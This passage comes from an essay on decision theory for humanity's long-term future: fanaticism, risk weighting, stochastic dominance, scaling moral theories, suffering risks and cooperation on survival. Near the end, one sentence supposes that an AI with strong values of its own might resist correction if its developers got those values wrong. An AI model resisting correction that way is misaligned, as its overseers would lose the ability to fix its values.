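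Barrett credits Kosonen and Cibinel with analysing this problem. It applies to the best future because anyone who already gives humanity a 1% chance of a near-best future can't use tail discounting to dismiss a project that raises that chance by a tiny amount.

Barrett is most attracted to a version that ignores tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference. The donor would then save the 1,000 lives in both cases. But small contributions can add up, as with the million people who together raise the chance of a near-best future by ten percentage points. With a threshold of one in a million, each person would ignore their own contribution of one in ten million. If they all chose some small certain good instead, they would lose the ten points. They could apply the threshold to the group's joint plan, but they would then need a rule for which people and decisions belong to the group.

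Greaves and colleagues note that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to problems much like Rio and Renzo's, and they cite Kosonen's work. Barrett replies more generally that some objections apply only to certain versions of anti-fanaticism and that others apply to fanatics too. That reply is a good reason not to adopt fanaticism just because its rivals have faults, but it doesn't resolve what the million donors should do.

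Uncertainty about which decision rule is right brings back the problem of averaging a reckless theory with others. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that if one is unsure whether to accept fanaticism or ignore very low risks, one should act as fanaticism recommends. Even with only 1% confidence in maximizing expected value, averaging across theories still gives the 0.001% gamble a value of 10¹⁵ utopias. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines possible remedies, including bounded value, risk weighting and a knowledge-based decision theory. The knowledge-based theory ignores what one *knows* won't happen, which could exclude a mugger's wild promise without a numerical threshold. It is less clear that it would exclude a 0.001% gamble with known odds, since many philosophers deny that the holder of a lottery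 ticket can know it will lose.

### More caution about risk

Someone could also count every possibility but give extra weight to the bad ones. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* does this by transforming probabilities before multiplying them by values. If a gamble yields a prize or nothing, its value is

r(p) × value of the prize

where p is the chance of winning and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which treats a 50% chance as if it were 25%.

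This caution has a large effect but doesn't eliminate fanaticism. The 0.001% chance counts as 1 in 10¹⁰, so a gamble on 10²² utopias is still worth 10¹² utopias. The break-even chance rises from 1 in 10²² to 1 in 10¹¹. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, unless utility also has a ceiling, a large enough prize can make up for how small the chance is, as long as it is above zero.

Strong caution is also harder to defend for repeated choices. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a policy of maximizing expected value. Suppose someone must choose a thousand times between one unit of value for certain and a 1% chance of 200 units. Always taking the certain unit yields 1,000 units, while always gambling yields 2,000 on average and has about a 93% chance of yielding more than 1,000.

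This argument is much weaker for the choice between common-sense utopia and the best future, because if a gamble fails and causes extinction, no one can try again. When the chance of success is very small, the series of gambles would also have to be impossibly long before a success became likely. If a billion people each took a million independent gambles with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of success, the chance that even one gamble succeeded would still be only about 0.1%.

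### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if another stochastically dominates it. Common-sense utopia has a better chance of being at least good, while the 0.001% gamble has a better chance of being superb. Considered alone, then, neither dominates the other, and people may choose either.

The rule seems too weak at first, since it would also let someone prefer the utopia to a 99% chance of the best future. Tarsney answers that people are uncertain about how much value the rest of the universe contains, and this uncertainty can make one option dominate another.

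His basic example is a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. For any total value L, the gamble brings the universe up to L if the value of everything else falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It prevents the universe from reaching L if the value of everything else exceeds L by less than one life and the gamble fails. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble makes reaching L more likely unless the probability is much more concentrated just above L than just below it. If this is true for every L, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

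Fairly modest uncertainty about the value of everything else is enough to keep the rule close to expected value in ordinary cases. Suppose someone is 95% confident that this value lies within 500 lives of her best estimate, with a particular bell-like distribution. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. If success would save 2,000 lives instead, the expected value is positive when p is above 0.025%, but the gamble dominates only when p is above about 0.3%. The rule therefore allows much more freedom to accept or refuse long shots than everyday risks.

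For a sure gain s and a small chance of an astronomical prize, Tarsney gives a rule of thumb. The long shot becomes compulsory when its probability is above roughly

s / (width of the middle half of one's estimates for everything else)

Suppose someone can either save 100 lives or reduce existential risk by one in a billion. She is required to reduce the risk if the middle half of her estimates spans considerably more than 10¹¹ lives. But when the probability of a prize is below the critical probability, making the prize larger never creates an obligation to pursue it. In Pascal's mugging, the victim may therefore keep his wallet however much the mugger promises.

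For common-sense utopia, the rule of thumb requires taking the 0.001% gamble once the middle half of one's estimates spans more than about 100,000 utopias. For a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸, the span would have to be about 10¹⁸ utopias. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is very wide, because there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe or the number of beings in it. A rule meant to permit caution might therefore require people to give up a guaranteed utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better.

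But the shape of the uncertainty matters as much as its width. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the rest of the universe contains almost no value, good or bad. Then 1% of her probability falls within a range narrower than the value of one utopia. By Tarsney's theorems, she may then refuse any gamble with a chance below about 1%, however widely the other 99% is spread. The rule also assumes that the value here adds to the value elsewhere, so it constrains someone who cares only about humanity's future much less.

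Tarsney accepts that, on his view, distant facts can affect what a person must do now. A common objection to a ceiling on value is similar. But the obligation comes from the person's *uncertainty* about those facts. He thinks people should take a seemingly fanatical gamble if it turns out to be stochastically dominant, because stochastic dominance is much harder to reject than an intuition about tiny probabilities.

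### Giving up a complete or consistent ranking

People who find each of the devil's trades attractive but reject the final gamble could abandon transitivity. They might accept 11,500 trades that together turn a guaranteed common-sense utopia into a 0.001% chance of something vastly better, and still rank the original utopia above the result. This fits most people's first reactions. But they would then give something up to return to the utopia, where they would have the same reason to start trading again.

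Such a cycle is a *money pump*, a series of trades that each seem attractive to a person but together leave them worse off. Kosonen lists vulnerability to money pumps among the arguments against fanaticism too, so this objection isn't decisive on its own.

Tarsney's later paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case still leads to cycles. An online *Summary* of the paper describes an anti-fanatic who can either improve every possible outcome of a prospect or move a small amount of probability to an astronomically better outcome. She always chooses the first, and after a series of such choices she can end up with a prospect she considers worse than the one she started with. To avoid this, she has to reject either a minimal dominance principle or the idea that every outcome could be better or worse.

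Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept incomplete preferences. On this view, the utopia and the gamble may be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone with such preferences is neither a fanatic nor an anti-fanatic about that choice.

Suppose someone can't decide between a linear view and one with a low ceiling, and ranks a gamble against common-sense utopia only when both views agree. Common-sense utopia is worth 1/10²² as much as the gamble's success on the first view and 0.8 times as much on the second. The gamble is then worse than the utopia if its chance of success is below 1 in 10²², better if the chance is above 80%, and incomparable in between. This person avoids fanaticism but gets no guidance on whether to take the gamble when its chance of success is 0.001%, 10% or 70%.

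She also has to be careful about sequences of choices. If the utopia and the gamble are incomparable, a slightly improved utopia will usually be incomparable with the gamble too. She could then permissibly exchange the improved utopia for the gamble, and the gamble for the original utopia, which is worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what she has already given up, but then what she may choose depends on her past choices as well as on the prospects in front of her.

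### Tiny chances and ordinary ones

The Pretty Good future, worth a hundredth of the best one on the earlier assumptions, is a better test of whether these rules concern only tiny probabilities than common-sense utopia is. Common-sense utopia is a poor test because, on a linear view, the best future is 10²² times as good as it. For each guaranteed future, the table shows the chance of success above which a gamble on the best future is better.

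| Rule | Against common-sense utopia | Against the Pretty Good future |
|---|---|---|
| Linear expected value | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 100 |
| Low ceiling on value | 8 in 10 | Almost certain |
| Risk weighting with r(p) = p² | 1 in 10¹¹ | 1 in 10 |
| Tail discounting, threshold 1 in 10,000 | Just over 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Dominance, with smooth uncertainty spanning 10⁹ utopias | About 1 in 10⁹, and optional below that | Optional at almost any chance |
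| Incomparable unless the linear and low-ceiling views agree | 8 in 10 | Almost certain |

A ceiling reduces the best future's advantage at every probability, and risk weighting does so at every probability except certainty. The incomparability in the table also extends to ordinary odds, because one of the two views has a ceiling. Tail discounting matters only for tiny chances, so it hardly changes the comparison with the Pretty Good future. Stochastic dominance can work similarly, but only when the uncertainty about everything else is wide compared with the futures at stake. In the table, that uncertainty is far too narrow for the Pretty Good future, so taking even a 90% chance of the best future is optional.

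## Should an acceptable future be put at risk for a chance of the best one?

Choosing between futures can be hard even when none of the probabilities is tiny. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with one that offers a much better chance of eutopia.

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside option | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

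They consider three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no limit in either direction. On the second, it has an upper and a lower limit. On the third, it has the same upper limit but no lower one, so a future can be bad without limit. The next table gives their illustrative values for the possible outcomes. Its last two rows give each option's expected value, with eutopia counted as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

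| | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| **Safe option** | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **Upside option** | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999 |

On the unbounded view, the upside option is twelve times as good as the safe one, and nearly all of the safe option's value comes from its 5% chance of eutopia. The safe option is better on both views with a ceiling. Even if extinction replaced dystopia, the upside option would be worth 0.70, still less than the safe option's 0.77, so the risk of dystopia is only part of the reason.

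### Why averaging needs a common scale

Suppose someone gives each view a one in three chance of being correct and averages the results. The safe option is then worth 0.53 and the upside option −333, which is far worse than extinction. Almost all of the difference comes from the view without a floor. Even if they gave that view only a 1 in 5,000 chance and split the rest equally between the other two, the safe option would still have the higher average. As in the earlier problem, a reckless theory dominates the average, but here it does so because of an enormous possible loss.

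These averages also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten leaves the theory unchanged but gives it ten times as much weight in an average.

If only the first two views are considered, each with a 50% chance of being right, the upside option averages 0.6 and the safe option 0.41. Dividing every value on the unbounded view by ten doesn't change how that view ranks gambles, but the upside option then averages 0.33 and the safe option 0.39, so the safe option comes out ahead. Choosing between these results requires knowing how the size of a gain on one view compares with the size of a gain on the other, and neither view contains that information.

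The safe option is better on two of the three equally likely views, so it would win if each view counted as one vote. Counting votes would avoid the problem, but it ignores how much is at stake on each view. The safe option would win by the same margin even if it were only slightly better on the two views with a ceiling and disastrously worse on the unbounded one.

### Three ways to set the scale

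The simplest way to set a common scale is to choose two outcomes and assume that the difference in value between them is the same on every theory. The averages above used extinction and the best future. One could instead use the worst future and extinction, or the worst future and the best. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed something similar to the last pair.

A second approach gives every theory the same *variance*, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread. One fixes a probability distribution over outcomes, calculates the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of each theory's values, and divides those values by it.

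A third approach matches theories in pairs. Suffering seems to be equally bad on the unbounded view and the view with only a ceiling, since both give the same answer whenever a choice involves only bad things. To give the worst future the same value on both, we multiply every value on the unbounded view by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling agree about every future better than extinction, so their values can stay as they are.

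The next table applies these methods to Moorhouse and MacAskill's values, with equal confidence in the three views. The variance calculation assumes a 10% chance of the best future, 60% of common-sense utopia, 29.5% of extinction and 0.5% of the worst future. Units differ between rows, so numbers can only be compared within a row.

| What is equal across theories | Safe option | Upside option | Better option |
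|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safe |
| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Worst future to best future | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| Variance | 0.70 | 0.68 | Safe, narrowly |
| Matched in pairs | 167 | 1,667 | Upside |

Under their own assumptions, Moorhouse and MacAskill also find that the safe option wins easily when the values of extinction and the best future are fixed, wins narrowly when variances are equal, and loses badly when theories are matched in pairs. The result changes with the scale even when the options, the theories and the confidence in each theory don't.

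They reject scales based on two fixed outcomes because those scales depend on the size of the universe. For example, someone in the 1920s who is deciding whether to save a thousand lives might learn that the part of the universe humanity could affect is a billion times larger than she thought. If the best future is always worth 1, the value of the thousand lives falls to a billionth of what it was on the unbounded view, but hardly changes on a view with a low ceiling. A discovery about distant galaxies would therefore force her to almost ignore the unbounded view when deciding whether to save a thousand people.

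They find equal variance more plausible because it makes the stakes generally no higher on one theory than on another. But the result depends on the starting probabilities. If the worst future has a 1% chance instead of 0.5%, the upside option scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.68. With a 0.1% chance, the safe option scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.13. A rarer dystopia reduces the spread of values on the view without a floor, and dividing by that smaller spread increases the view's penalty for dystopia. People who think dystopia is very unlikely in general therefore give it more weight in this choice.

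The result of matching theories in pairs depends on which judgement one matches. If the unbounded view and the views with a ceiling are matched on common-sense utopia instead of the worst future, the multiplier is 8,000 rather than 10,000, and the upside option is still about nine times as good. But these matches rest on intuitions about what different theories have in common, so someone with different intuitions could choose another scale.

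Whatever the method, Moorhouse and MacAskill want the scale to stay the same from one decision to the next. If the scale depended on the options available, a person could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Should the unbounded view have the most influence?

Under both methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, the difference between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the others. They conclude that this view should tend to have the most influence on choices between options that are all better than extinction. In the paired version of the example, it determines the answer even when one of the options includes dystopia. The upside option is better if the unbounded view has more than about an 8% chance of being correct and the other two views split the remaining probability equally. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such comparisons "very thorny"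 and don't put much confidence in any one result.

They also mention an objection based on what each theory would imply before anyone knew what the universe was like. Imagine that one person represents the unbounded view and another represents a view with a low ceiling. The two must divide influence over human decisions in two equally likely universes, one with a million times as many resources as the other. Each representative starts with half the influence in both.

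The first representative cares a million times as much about the larger universe as about the smaller one, so she would gladly give up all her influence in the smaller one for one extra percentage point of influence in the larger one. Her colleague cares about both universes equally, so he would accept the trade. If people then found themselves in the smaller universe and kept to this agreement, they would ignore the unbounded view.

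The reachable universe is finite, and some possible universes might offer infinite value, so the objection could leave the unbounded view with very little influence here. The objection also avoids the strange result about astronomy, because discovering more galaxies would give the unbounded view more influence rather than less.

But nobody has made this agreement. Someone who thinks the unbounded view is probably correct may see no reason to ignore it because of a bargain that imaginary representatives would have struck. This universe may also not be one of the small ones. If there is any chance of creating infinite value here, the first representative would want to keep her influence.

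### How bad could the failures be?

The unbounded view in the table assumes that the worst future is as bad as the best one is good. If the worst future is instead w times as bad, the upside option is worth 0.7 − 0.1w. It is worse than the safe option when w is above 6.5, and worse than extinction when w is above 7. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, a range that includes both thresholds. His estimate already allows for moral uncertainty, so applying it to a single view may count some of that uncertainty twice. Still, a moderate extra weight on suffering can make the gamble worse than the safe option, even on the view most favourable to the gamble.

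Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On their view, even eutopia could be a problem, because a tiny fraction of its vast population could still be a huge number of people in agony. If one life in 10¹⁸ were unrelieved agony, common-sense utopia, with 10¹⁸ lives over a billion years, would contain one such life, and a future with Bostrom's largest estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives would contain 10⁴⁰. Magnus Vinding, who writes about the ethics of reducing suffering, calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem" in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* He asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the constant torment of trillions of beings, and thinks we should expect a very large civilization to contain suffering on that scale.

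The total view implies that a future with vast suffering could be better than one in which everyone lives well. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this especially disturbing consequence the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 100 in one population, while in another a trillion people have a wellbeing of −100 and 10¹⁶ others have a wellbeing of 0.1. Total wellbeing is 10¹² in the first and 9 × 10¹⁴ in the second, so the second is better on the total view, even though a trillion people live in torment and everyone else's life is barely good.

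The view that nothing can outweigh one life of agony also has disturbing consequences. It implies that extinction is better than a wonderful future containing a single such life. Even a tiny chance of that life could be enough to make extinction better, which is as extreme as letting a tiny chance of utopia outweigh everything else. A person can avoid both results by allowing happiness to outweigh suffering at a high but finite rate, but the Very Repugnant Conclusion then returns for large enough populations.

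The failures might also be more likely than the successes. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding gives reasons to expect technology to eventually approach its physical limits. Agents with almost any goal benefit from better computers, energy sources and machines, so progress doesn't require a shared plan. At present rates of growth, computing could reach its limit within about 250 years. He thinks such "optimized futures" have perhaps more than a 10% chance of happening and would probably contain the most sentient beings.

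Vinding adds that the same technology is compatible with many values and institutions, so he suggests prioritizing them over faster technical progress. His argument suggests that a civilization could acquire the power to fill galaxies with minds whether or not it cared how those minds felt, though it doesn't show that optimized futures would be bad.

A civilization that aims at something valuable and misses may also produce suffering more easily than value. A great future may need happiness, freedom, friendship and much else together, so that leaving out one could ruin it, while agony is terrible on its own. In the five-factor model of fragile value, the median future is worth about 0.015 of the best one. If a society also spends 1% of its resources on suffering as intense as the best happiness, and that suffering counts four times as much, that subtracts 0.04 and makes the median future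 worse than extinction.

This example probably overstates the danger. Few people would deliberately create such intense suffering, and suffering that arises as a side effect would usually be much less concentrated. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on a vast scale) warns that people might exploit future minds without intending to hurt them. It describes the worst outcomes as much less likely than extinction, but argues that extra work on preventing them could be especially valuable because so few people do it and because avoiding the worst may be easier than ensuring a utopia.

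On the view without a floor, the upside option's chance of dystopia would have to fall from 10% to below 0.007% just for the option to be better than extinction.

A person might also object to the gamble because of her attitude to risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that theories which give extra weight to the worst cases don't support the usual efforts to secure a long future, and sometimes favour bringing extinction forward. Take a future with a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Its expected value is 0.2. With the cautious function from Buchak's theory, r(p) = p², it is worth

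−1 + 0.6² × 2 = −0.28

This makes it worse than extinction. The paper takes no position on what to conclude, and notes that many people will take the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's choice, the same function reduces the value of the upside option from 0.6 to 0.3 on the unbounded view, and that of the safe option from 0.05 to about 0.003. Caution alone therefore doesn't make the safe option better than the upside option, because nearly all the safe option's value on that view comes from a small chance of eutopia.

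### Risking other people's lives

Choosing the upside option might be wrong even if it had the higher expected value on every theory. With eight billion people alive, the extra 15 percentage points of extinction risk amount to 1.2 billion expected deaths. At the $10 million per life that the US government uses for small risks, the loss would be about 30 times the world's total wealth. Many of the people at risk would be delighted with common-sense utopia and never agreed to give it up.

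Consent can't be necessary for every risk. Drivers and power stations endanger people who never agreed to it, and even the safe option has a 5% risk of extinction. But driving imposes very small risks, and most people benefit from a society that allows it. The upside option imposes a large additional risk on everyone to create a future that some of them don't want. Its supporters might reply that future people can't consent to losing eutopia either, but this reply is weak on a person-affecting view, because people who never exist aren't deprived of anything.

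Whether safety is in the interests of people alive now, however, depends on how much they could gain from the best future. Under the earlier assumptions about dividing the galaxies, common-sense utopia could be worth either 0.82 or only 0.31 of the best future to someone alive today. The safe option is worth 0.79 or 0.33 to that person, respectively. If dystopia is as bad for them as eutopia is good, the upside option is worth 0.6 in both cases. A person who could use several galaxies might therefore want the gamble for selfish reasons, but that wouldn't give them the right to impose it on people who couldn't use that much.

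MacAskill says that obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival. He adds that he isn't arguing for abandoning common sense, especially where following abstract arguments would mean doing something harmful.

He leaves open whether a great future has to come about by a just or legitimate process. If it does, a eutopia that began with a gamble forced on everyone would be worth less than 1. On the unbounded view, the eutopia would have to lose nearly 80% of its value before the safe option became better. Someone who thinks injustice makes an act wrong, whatever its results, could reject the gamble even if the loss were much smaller.

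### Defecting from the effort to survive

The Effective Altruism Forum post on utopia and doom treated an AI that served ordinary human values as a mediocre result. A commenter replied that such an AI sounded like a big win, and accused the post of advocating defection in a prisoner's dilemma, because utilitarians would promote their own values while benefiting from everyone else's work to prevent extinction. The commenter argued that if every religious and political movement did the same, everyone might die.

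For example, suppose ten groups each want a different utopia. If they all work on survival, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. Each group that promotes its own utopia instead reduces this chance by five percentage points. Each group values its own utopia at 1 and any other future in which humanity survives at 0.1.

| What the groups do | Chance of survival | Chance of own utopia if humanity survives | Expected value for a group |
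|---|---|---|---|
| All work on survival | 90% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Only this group defects | 85% | 20% | 0.24 |
| All defect | 40% | 10% | 0.08 |

Any group gains if it alone defects, but if all the groups defect, their efforts cancel out and each gets less than half of what it would have had if they had all cooperated.

Others in the discussion answered that people can cooperate without forgetting their own values, and can judge each compromise by how well it would serve those values. One participant argued that even a superintelligence that faithfully followed ordinary values might be a catastrophe, because people would probably not endorse those values if they were wiser. He suggested that everyone could cooperate on giving AI the values people would reach after better reflection.

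The commenter who made the accusation agreed that this might win wide support. He objected to utilitarians acting as if they already knew what the reflection would conclude. The charge therefore applies most strongly to people who try to build their favourite utopia into an AI, and much less to those who want a fair process for choosing, as in MacAskill's viatopia.

### Improving the future without the gamble

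Moorhouse and MacAskill's two options trade safety against upside, but many ways of improving the future might not increase the risk of extinction. Suppose a reform to the safe option raises the chance of eutopia from 5% to 10% and lowers the chance of common-sense utopia from 90% to 85%, leaving the chance of extinction at 5%. Expected value doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 on the unbounded view and rises from 0.77 to 0.78 on both views with a ceiling. Because the reform is better on all three views, choosing it doesn't require a common scale.

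The reform would have to be very safe, though. On the view without a floor, raising the chance of dystopia by one in a million would cancel the whole gain.

Besides the earlier proposals about control of AGI, space and digital minds, MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well as being *corrigible*, or willing to accept correction. Other possibilities are to slow the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and to use AI to help people deliberate.

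Cooperation could also improve the future without changing anyone's values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers people who care somewhat about shared moral goods, such as other people's welfare, but more about selfish ones. For example, a million people might each have one unit of resources. Spending a unit on oneself is worth 1 to that person, while spending it on a moral good is worth 0.001 to each of the million. Each person does better by spending their own unit on themselves, but if everyone spends on the moral good, each gains 1,000 instead of 1.

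A dictator with all the resources would have no such reason to cooperate, because he would compare only his own 1 with his own 0.001. Forethought tentatively concludes that society should spread power fairly widely and make it easier for people to fund moral goods together. The gains would be much smaller if people disagreed about which goods were moral, or if one group's moral good offended another.

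Some of these measures could affect survival after all. An AI with strong values of its own might resist correction if its developers had got those values slightly wrong. Slowing one country's AI programme might leave a less careful rival in the lead. Whether a proposal leaves the risk of extinction at 5% therefore depends on its details.

Critics also doubt that survival and improvement are separate kinds of work. In the *Discussion Thread* for the Effective Altruism Forum's debate week on the subject, one participant pointed out that many global catastrophes would not kill everyone, and that ordinary policy work addresses many dangers at once. Another thought the future would probably be good if civilization survived, but not robustly so. A third argued that most people already want humanity to continue, so altruists should focus on preventing a future full of suffering.

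A commenter in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* thought Forethought relied on too specific a picture of life after AGI, including an intelligence explosion and helpful tools for reasoning. Since experts expect many different futures, the commenter wanted people to prepare for a wide range. A reply noted that uncertainty about which future will happen doesn't mean that many will happen together, just as uncertainty about an election doesn't mean all the candidates will share power. That is correct, but the practical worry remains, because a reform designed for one future may be useless or harmful in another.
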